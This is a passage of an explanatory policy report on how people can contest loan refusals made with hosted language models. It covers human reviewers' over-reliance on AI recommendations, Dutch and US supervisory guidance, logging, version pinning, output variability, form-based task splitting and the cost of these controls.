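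A bank can address the two most common reasons people don't complain by explaining in the refusal letter how to appeal and to whom. It can do little to persuade people who see no point in complaining, except uphold appeals when the customer is right.

### How far reviewers follow a machine

When someone appeals, the law often relies on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies. It concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance about faulty tools. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they may use an algorithm.

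Newer experiments mostly support this conclusion. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for job interviews in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and select three people. The résumés were of similar quality but signalled the candidates' race through names and memberships. Each participant was meant to complete one scenario without recommendations and three with simulated AI recommendations. In the moderate versions, the recommendations favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had in the researchers' tests. In the severe versions, they favoured one group every time.

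Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants also favoured it, in up to 90% of cases. They followed recommendations whether these matched or contradicted common racial stereotypes. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

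The candidates in the experiment were about equally good, so no single résumé could show a participant that the recommendation was wrong. The loan officer, by contrast, has payslips that contradict the model. The experiment is a better guide to cases where a reviewer has to judge something vague, such as whether an applicant seems reliable.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to banking in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of real people, who had earlier received money and decided how much of it to pay back. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for a task. One group decided without a model. The rest saw grades from one of two simple statistical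 models, neither of them a language model. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also used LIME to show how each characteristic had affected the grade. Participants followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

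Yet the participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was much better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. A bank whose staff behaved this way could show that they often disagreed with its model and still pass on the model's bias.

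Expert knowledge doesn't reliably protect reviewers from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

Errors are probably hardest to catch when the system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people making judgments with the help of AI output they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is difficult to give people in this position useful assistance. Nevada's referees will be in the same position if their drafting tool meets its target of nine correct rulings in ten.

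### Deciding first

People's judgments are pulled toward the first figure or label they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer. Earlier research on people found that this reduces excessive reliance on the machine, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which itself tests a language model.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions when they are made to think for themselves. The 199 participants replaced ingredients to make meals healthier. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. These others accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but still accepted some. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited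 more.

These results support having the reviewer open the model's output last, as in a fresh decision. They also suggest that loan officers will dislike this order and look for ways around it. A bank that wants officers to follow it should have the software hide the output until the officer has entered a decision and reasons.

### Whether explanations help the reviewer

*Trusting the Tool* notes that showing reviewers the model's reasons can make them rely more on its wrong answers, but reduces that reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this reduction in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped them reject wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation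 made the answer quick to check.

A general explanation of how a system works may not help at all. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

The explanation "unstable income" is almost useless to the loan officer, because checking it means assessing the whole file. "First job ended in March, according to payslip 4" is much better, because the officer can open payslips 4 and 5, see that the pay continues, and reject the claim in under a minute. The officer can do this even if the claim played no part in the refusal. The bank should therefore ask the model to cite the page behind each factual statement, and still have the officer look for relevant pages the model did not cite.

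### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has published the most detailed official advice on these problems. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), its consultation draft from March, describes what an organisation needs for a person's involvement in a decision to count as meaningful. The draft mainly concerns whether a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person took part, but it notes that the same points matter when someone asks for human intervention afterwards. The authority issued the final guidance in July.

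The draft warns about anchoring, where a reviewer who first sees the label "potential fraudster", or a score in red, judges the rest of the file differently. It suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm does and comparing the results. Organisations can also mix in cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is a suspect.

Under the authority's draft, competent reviewers should understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, and without that understanding they would essentially have to assess the whole case again. Nobody at the bank knows how its hosted model arrived at "unstable income", so by the authority's reasoning the bank's reviewer can't just check the output and has to make a new decision.

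Reviewers also need enough time and a manageable workload. The draft sets no minimum time per case, since this depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. A bank officer who has two minutes per appeal, for example, will find it nearly impossible to compare two sets of payslips.

Reviewers also need to be free in practice to disagree with the algorithm. In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Staff could correct the result but rarely did. Their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to make corrections because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch authority concludes that organisations should check the quality of reviewers' work but not punish them for mistakes they make when they overrule the algorithm. It adds that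 badly handled checks can also discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm.

### What override rates show

An override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's answer. The final Dutch guidance, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, calls for organisations to monitor such rates. The draft treats them only as a "starting point for further investigation", which is as much weight as they can bear. Suppose three officers each review 1,000 refusals, of which the model got 50 wrong:

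| | Refusals overridden | Correct overrides | Wrong refusals left standing | Good refusals wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 50 (5%) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer B | 50 (5%) | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Officer C | 2 (0.2%) | 2 | 48 | 0 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A corrects every error, while B leaves 40 uncorrected and adds 40 new ones. C's low rate is a warning sign only because the model is known to be wrong in 5% of refusals. If the model made only two mistakes in 1,000, C's record would be perfect. An override rate close to zero is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping only if the bank has measured the model's errors some other way. Even without that measurement, a rate that low would support an applicant's argument that the model was the real decision-maker, as in the *SCHUFA* case.

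The draft's better suggestion is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. A precise estimate needs a fair number of files. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about ten points either way. The planted errors should include plausible misreadings of documents, since an officer who notices an income of minus 300 euros may still miss two overlapping jobs.

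### Where review works

Some reviewers catch a system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

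They did not know about the fault, but they had information besides the score, including the caller's account and the family's records. The participants in the résumé experiment had nothing comparable to check the recommendation against. The bankers in the Italian and German experiment saw only the six characteristics that the generic model used, so they had no independent evidence that it was wrong about a particular person.

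Medicare Advantage appeals also have features that the experiments lacked. The doctor can add documents and argue for the patient, and federal rules require the insurer to assign the appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. If the refusal was on medical grounds, that person must be a doctor with suitable expertise. Most of these appeals succeed, even though the insurer has a financial interest in rejecting them.

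The bank can give the loan appeal the same features. The payslips are independent evidence, the applicant can add employment contracts, and a second officer can decide. The appeal will instead resemble the résumé experiment if the officer receives the model's summary and a button marked "confirm", or if the dispute is about a judgment that no document can settle, however much time the officer has.

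Good reviewers can't help people who never appeal. If the model wrongly refused 1,000 people and 11.5% of them appealed, as in Medicare Advantage, a perfect reviewer would correct 115 refusals. If 30% appealed, a reviewer who missed half the errors would correct 150. People with a good case may appeal more often than others, which would raise both totals. Even so, a bank with limited money might correct more wrong refusals by making appeals easy and well known than by training its reviewers to catch every error.

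## Can the deployer's own controls make up for what it cannot see?

A bank that can't inspect its model still decides how to use it. It can record every input and output, keep using the same version, check the output against something else, or limit the model's role. Auditors call these safeguards compensating controls because they make up for a missing one, in this case inspection of the model. The better these controls work, the weaker the case for banning opaque models or forcing providers to open them.

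### What bank supervisors have asked for

Banks were buying models with secret code long before language models existed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing models, known as SR 11-7. According to a summary by GARP (2015), an association of risk managers, a bank without full access to a vendor's code may have to rely more on varying the inputs and on benchmarking, which means comparing the results with another model's. The bank should also keep checking the model's results against what happened to its own customers, and plan for the model becoming unavailable. *Validating Vendor Models*, a guide by the consultancy RiskSpan, adds that the bank needs in-house knowledge in case the vendor goes out of business.

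In April 2026 the agencies replaced this with shorter, looser guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| If the vendor withholds code | Rely more on varying inputs and on benchmarking | Validate the model anyway; benchmarking is one option |
| After the bank starts using the model | Monitor it against the bank's own outcomes | Monitor it and analyse outcomes |
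| If the vendor stops supplying it | Have a contingency plan | No specific advice |
| Generative AI, including language models | No specific rule | Out of scope |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

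The agencies left generative AI out of their guidance on model risk because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still manage such tools under their general risk controls, according to a note by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. But those controls do not cover how to validate a model that reads payslips, and the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work this out themselves.

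In the same bulletin, the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. As of 2 December, OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request. It did list draft guidance on suppliers in general, which the agencies published in September. They extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

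Examiners have received more help than banks. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mostly to generative systems. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework suggests that a bank may adapt its checks to models that vary in their answers or that a supplier keeps updating. For uses with serious consequences, a bank may also test how it would suspend the system and switch to another process, which partly restores the contingency planning that the April guidance dropped. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have their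 own list of questions and documents for AI examinations.

A bank that fully followed the 2011 guidance could still fail to notice that its model had wrongly refused the applicant with two jobs. Comparing a model's output with real outcomes shows which approved borrowers failed to repay. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refused everyone with two jobs could do very well on this test. The guidance also defines model risk as the risk of "adverse financial consequences", and one lost customer costs a bank very little. The bank has to look for wrong refusals, for example by having people decide a random sample of cases again or by lending to a few of the applicants its model refused.

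### Complete logs

A complete log of the loan case contains the uploaded documents, the exact instructions, the model's version and settings, the full output, and what the loan officer saw and did. All of this passes through the bank's own systems.

The log is most useful when a fact is wrong, because it contains both the payslips and the false statement about them. It can also help an applicant who argues that no person really decided, because the timestamps will show if the officer had the file open for only nine seconds before confirming the refusal.

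The bank's log may not contain what the model received. Some hosted services shrink a scanned page before the model processes it, so the log could hold a sharp payslip when the model got a blurred one. The log also usually lacks the full reasoning text from the provider's model. The bank controls the log and could lose or edit it. It can reduce that risk for the model's output by sending the applicant a copy with the refusal letter.

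Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, but the applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months may have no evidence left if it is sued later. In the EU, the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and bank statements contain a lot of it. A sensible compromise is to keep the log until the applicant can no longer sue, and to let only staff who handle appeals and audits open it.

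Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog, proposes that an internal auditor use these records to review a sample of refusals. The auditor would check whether the bank can reconstruct what led to each refusal and whether the stated reasons match. A bank using a hosted language model will often fail the second check.

### Fixing the version

Providers commonly offer a model under a general name, which points to the newest version, and under dated names for particular versions. Version pinning means using a dated name. Without it, the bank might validate one version in January and use another to refuse applicants in June.

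Pinning the model version matters most when the applicant objects to the reason or alleges discrimination, because both usually require testing the model that made the decision. It also keeps the bank's earlier test results relevant. However, the provider may still change the software around the model, such as the filters that screen inputs.

Pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. Depending on the service, the bank's requests then fail or go to a newer model. In late 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. An applicant who appeals after eight months could easily be too late. Anthropic also promised that year to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, but preserving the weights doesn't by itself let customers run the model.

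When the bank receives notice that a model version will be retired, it should identify the refusals that people can still appeal and run any tests it may need while that version is available. For later appeals, it will have only the log and the test results it saved. These are enough to correct a misread payslip but may not be enough to show that the model counted a second employer against people.

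An old version also keeps its faults. If the newer one reads payslips better, the bank should use it for new applications and keep the old one only for appeals, for as long as it can.

### Running the case again

With the log and the same model version, the bank can resubmit the refused file, but the answer may differ even though the file and instructions are the same.

#### Why identical inputs give different outputs

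A language model writes one token at a time. For each token it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. If $p_i$ is the original probability of candidate $i$, the adjusted one is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model answers without writing any reasoning first, and gives "decline" a probability of 80% and "approve" 20%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the probability of "decline" rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. At zero, the software always picks "decline". The bank then gets consistent answers but can no longer see from them that the case was fairly close. Some hosted models don't let customers change the temperature.

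Even at zero, the answers can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them up. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many customers' requests it is processing together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied words the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then change too.

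In 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. They then changed the software so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on the server's load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the fastest version of the changed software took about 60% longer than the standard software. A bank can make this change on its own machines, but on a hosted service the provider would have to make it.

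#### What repeated runs show

If a model declines a file 80% of the time, there is about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that five runs will all return "decline". So five identical refusals do not show that the answer is stable. If every run returns "decline", the bank can be 95% confident that the model's approval rate for that file is below 45% after five runs, below 14% after 20 and below 5% after 60. At 5 cents a run, 60 runs cost 3 euros.

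Variation between runs on the same file mainly helps someone who argues that the bank should not have used the system. An applicant whose file gets "approve" in one run out of five can fairly ask why the bank acted on one of the other four.

A bank that runs each file several times would do better to send any file with mixed answers to a loan officer than to follow the majority. A majority vote over five runs would decline this file 94% of the time. If the refusals come from a misread payslip, the vote would make the wrong result more consistent. With referral to a loan officer, five extra runs would catch about two thirds of refused files like this one, but they would never catch a file that the model misreads every time.

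### Splitting the task

A bank can give the model less to decide by having it only read the documents and fill in a form. The applicant then confirms the entries, and a published rule makes the decision. The form should contain only facts that a document can prove, such as the employer's name, the monthly pay and the dates of the first and last payslips. A field such as "stable income: yes or no" would return the decision to the model.

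For the applicant with two jobs, the mistake would appear on the form as "first job ended in March", and they could correct it before the bank refused the application.

The confirmation step matters because small error rates add up. Suppose the model gets each field right 98% of the time, a form has ten fields, and errors are independent. Then about 82% of forms ($0.98^{10}$) are correct, and 18% contain at least one error. If applicants correct nine errors in ten, only 2% of forms still contain one. If they correct half because they tap "confirm" without reading, about 10% do. Current models may well do worse than 98% on messy documents, since the best one in the mortgage test described earlier scored about 81% on questions about bank statements.

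Applicants also have a reason to correct only the errors that hurt them, so the bank has to check their corrections against the documents and also check some of the entries that favour them.

Splitting helps with more grounds of appeal than any other control. A wrong fact appears as a visible entry, and an applicant who thinks the reason is bad can challenge the published rule. A supervisor can check for discrimination by applying the rule to every form the bank has stored and comparing the results for women and men, without querying the model. Errors in the forms themselves need a separate check. The rule also lets the bank give the explanation that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires, because it states the principles the bank actually applied.

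Rudin's credit competition suggests that the rule need not make lending decisions much worse, but the form can only be as good as the model's reading.

The US Federal Reserve does not count fixed rules as models unless they are based on statistical, economic or financial theories, and its guidance on models excludes generative AI. A loan tool that combines a language model with a plain rule about income could therefore fall outside the guidance, even though its decisions would be much easier to appeal than those of the statistical models the guidance covers.

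Some decisions, such as whether a worker had good cause to quit, don't fit on a form.

### A second model or a scorecard as a check

The bank could also apply the supervisors' benchmark to single cases. It would compare each of the model's refusals with the output of a second model or a simple scorecard, and send the case to an officer when the two differ.

A second language model used to check the first catches fewer mistakes than its own accuracy suggests, because models tend to share errors. Suppose each model misreads 5% of files. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would also misread only 5% of the files the first got wrong. If it instead misreads half of those files in the same way, the check misses half of the first model's errors.

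A scorecard that takes its data from the form the model filled in will repeat any mistakes in that form. If the model records "one recent job" for an applicant who has two, the scorecard will score that entry correctly and confirm the refusal. The check needs information that did not pass through the model, such as the employers' names and dates that the applicant typed into the application. If the applicant reports two current jobs and the form shows one, an officer should look at the payslips.

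Comparing the model's answer with that of the bank's own scorecard helps the bank find wrong facts. If the two use the same facts but give different answers, the difference can also point to a questionable reason. But if the bank developed its scorecard from past decisions that disadvantaged part-time workers, the two may give the same answer because both are unfair.

### Models the bank can run itself

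A bank that downloads an open-weight model can keep the exact version for as long as it likes, even if the developer retires it. The bank can also log the full reasoning text and use software that gives the same answer to the same file every time. A model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which would cost about 8 euros a month to store at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte. If a court wanted to rerun a refusal four years later, the bank could rent a suitable server for four hours, which would cost 80 euros at 20 euros an hour.

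Running the model all day on a server at the same price would cost about 175,000 euros a year, whereas the hosted service would charge 5,000 euros for 100,000 applications at 5 cents each. If applicants can wait, a bank could process applications in batches and rent the server for fewer hours.

With access to the weights, the bank's experts can look for the cause of a suspected fault. Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data, although a few publish both, such as the nonprofit Ai2 with its OLMo models.

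An open model may also read payslips less accurately than the best hosted one, and more wrong refusals would be a serious drawback, even with better records. The bank should compare the two on its own files before choosing. American banks should also consider that several leading open models come from China. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

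### Contract terms

Several of these controls depend on the provider's cooperation. With appeals in mind, a bank should ask for:

- access to the pinned version for as long as applicants can appeal
- reruns by the provider if it retires the version earlier
- storage of the full reasoning text, with release to the bank on request
- permission to show the provider's answers to the applicant and to a court

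European banks have some legal support in these negotiations. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to plan for a technology supplier's exit and to secure rights of access, inspection and audit when the service supports a critical or important function. A tool that handles most of a bank's loan applications probably supports such a function. But the act's purpose is to keep services secure and running, so a provider could argue that it doesn't give the bank a right to examine the model's weights.

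In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* states that using an outside company does not reduce a bank's responsibility. This helps the applicant hold the bank to account, but it doesn't require the provider to agree to anything. If the provider promises to keep the reasoning text and then deletes it, the bank may get compensation, but the applicant still won't have the evidence.

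### Holding off the consequences

An appeal does less good if the harm happens while the person waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits.

Suspending a decision during an appeal helps on every ground of appeal, because the person doesn't have to prove anything first. It also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly. The cost to the agency depends on how many people lose. If 100 people each receive 800 euros a month during a two-month appeal and 60 of them lose, the agency has paid out 96,000 euros that it may struggle to recover. If it had stopped the payments, the 40 people who won would have gone without 64,000 euros they were entitled to, and some might have missed their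 rent.

Suspending a loan refusal while it is contested gives the applicant nothing, since they never had the money. The bank can still keep the offered interest rate open, avoid reporting the refusal to a credit agency, and promise an answer within a few days, but these steps don't help someone who needs the money immediately.

### What the controls cost and whether they work

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year, refuses 30,000 and handles 1,500 appeals. Staff time costs 40 euros an hour. These figures and the other assumptions in this table are invented.

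| Control | Assumption | Cost for one year's applications |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept for five years | 12 megabytes per application, 2 cents per gigabyte a month | 1,440 euros |
| Five extra runs of each refusal | 5 cents a run | 7,500 euros |
| Checking applicants' corrections | One applicant in ten corrects something; 5 minutes each | 33,300 euros |
| Checking disagreements with a scorecard | 8% of refusals; 20 minutes each | 32,000 euros |
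| Fresh decisions on appeal | 40 minutes each | 40,000 euros |

The total is about 114,000 euros, or 1.14 euros per application. If the model saves 20 minutes of reading per application, it saves the bank 1.3 million euros a year, and these controls would cost less than a tenth of that. The table leaves out the cost of building the software, which would be much higher per application for a small bank with 2,000 applications.

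The evidence is stronger for some controls than for others. The experiment at Thinking Machines Lab shows that a model can be made to give the same answer each time to the same input. Logs were useful in the humanities grants case. Rudin's results support using a readable rule for data in columns. The evidence is weakest for having applicants confirm the form, and much of the benefit of splitting the task depends on that step. Published studies don't seem to have measured how many misread payslips real applicants notice. A bank could find out cheaply by recording how often applicants correct an entry and having staff check a few hundred confirmed forms against the documents.

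### The refused loan with these controls

Suppose the bank had rebuilt its process before the applicant with two jobs applied. The model would only fill in the form, and the published rule would use the same criteria as the fresh decision described earlier.

The applicant uploads payslips from two employers. The model attributes some of the first employer's payslips to the second and enters "first job ended in March". An automatic check compares that date with the dates of the payslips, but it finds no conflict because it uses the employers' names from the model's form. The applicant confirms the form on a phone without reading it closely. The form shows one job paying 950 euros and living costs of 1,300, so the rule refuses the loan.

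The letter arrives the same day. It explains that an AI model read the documents, that the form shows the first job ending in March, and that the remaining income is too low under the rule. It includes the form, the rule and a link for objections. The applicant now spots the error, which was not apparent from the words "unstable income", and objects on Tuesday. The bank keeps the offered interest rate available.

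On Wednesday an officer who has not seen the form reads the payslips and enters both jobs. Under the rule's calculation, 368 euros now remain after the repayment, more than the required 300, so the bank approves the loan. The appeal took 40 minutes of staff time, which cost about 27 euros, and nobody had to rerun the model or call the provider.

The officer records the cause, and the bank searches its logs for other refusals where the form shows one job ending and the payslips come from a second employer. It finds 200. Checking them takes 67 hours and costs about 2,700 euros. If 90 turn out to be wrong, the bank can write to all 90 applicants, including those who never appealed. It also changes the automatic check to use the employer names that applicants type in themselves.

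The bank still doesn't know why the model confuses employers, and next month the model may confuse something else that no check covers. If the applicant had instead claimed that the rule disadvantages women, a supervisor could have used the stored forms to test that claim.

The same controls would help less if a person were refused unemployment benefit after quitting a job. The agency could log everything, keep the model version fixed and run the file 60 times, but it could not check whether a supervisor's behaviour gave the claimant good cause to leave as it could check a date on a payslip. If the model filled in "good cause: no", applying the published rule would only repeat the model's judgment, so a referee would still have to decide.
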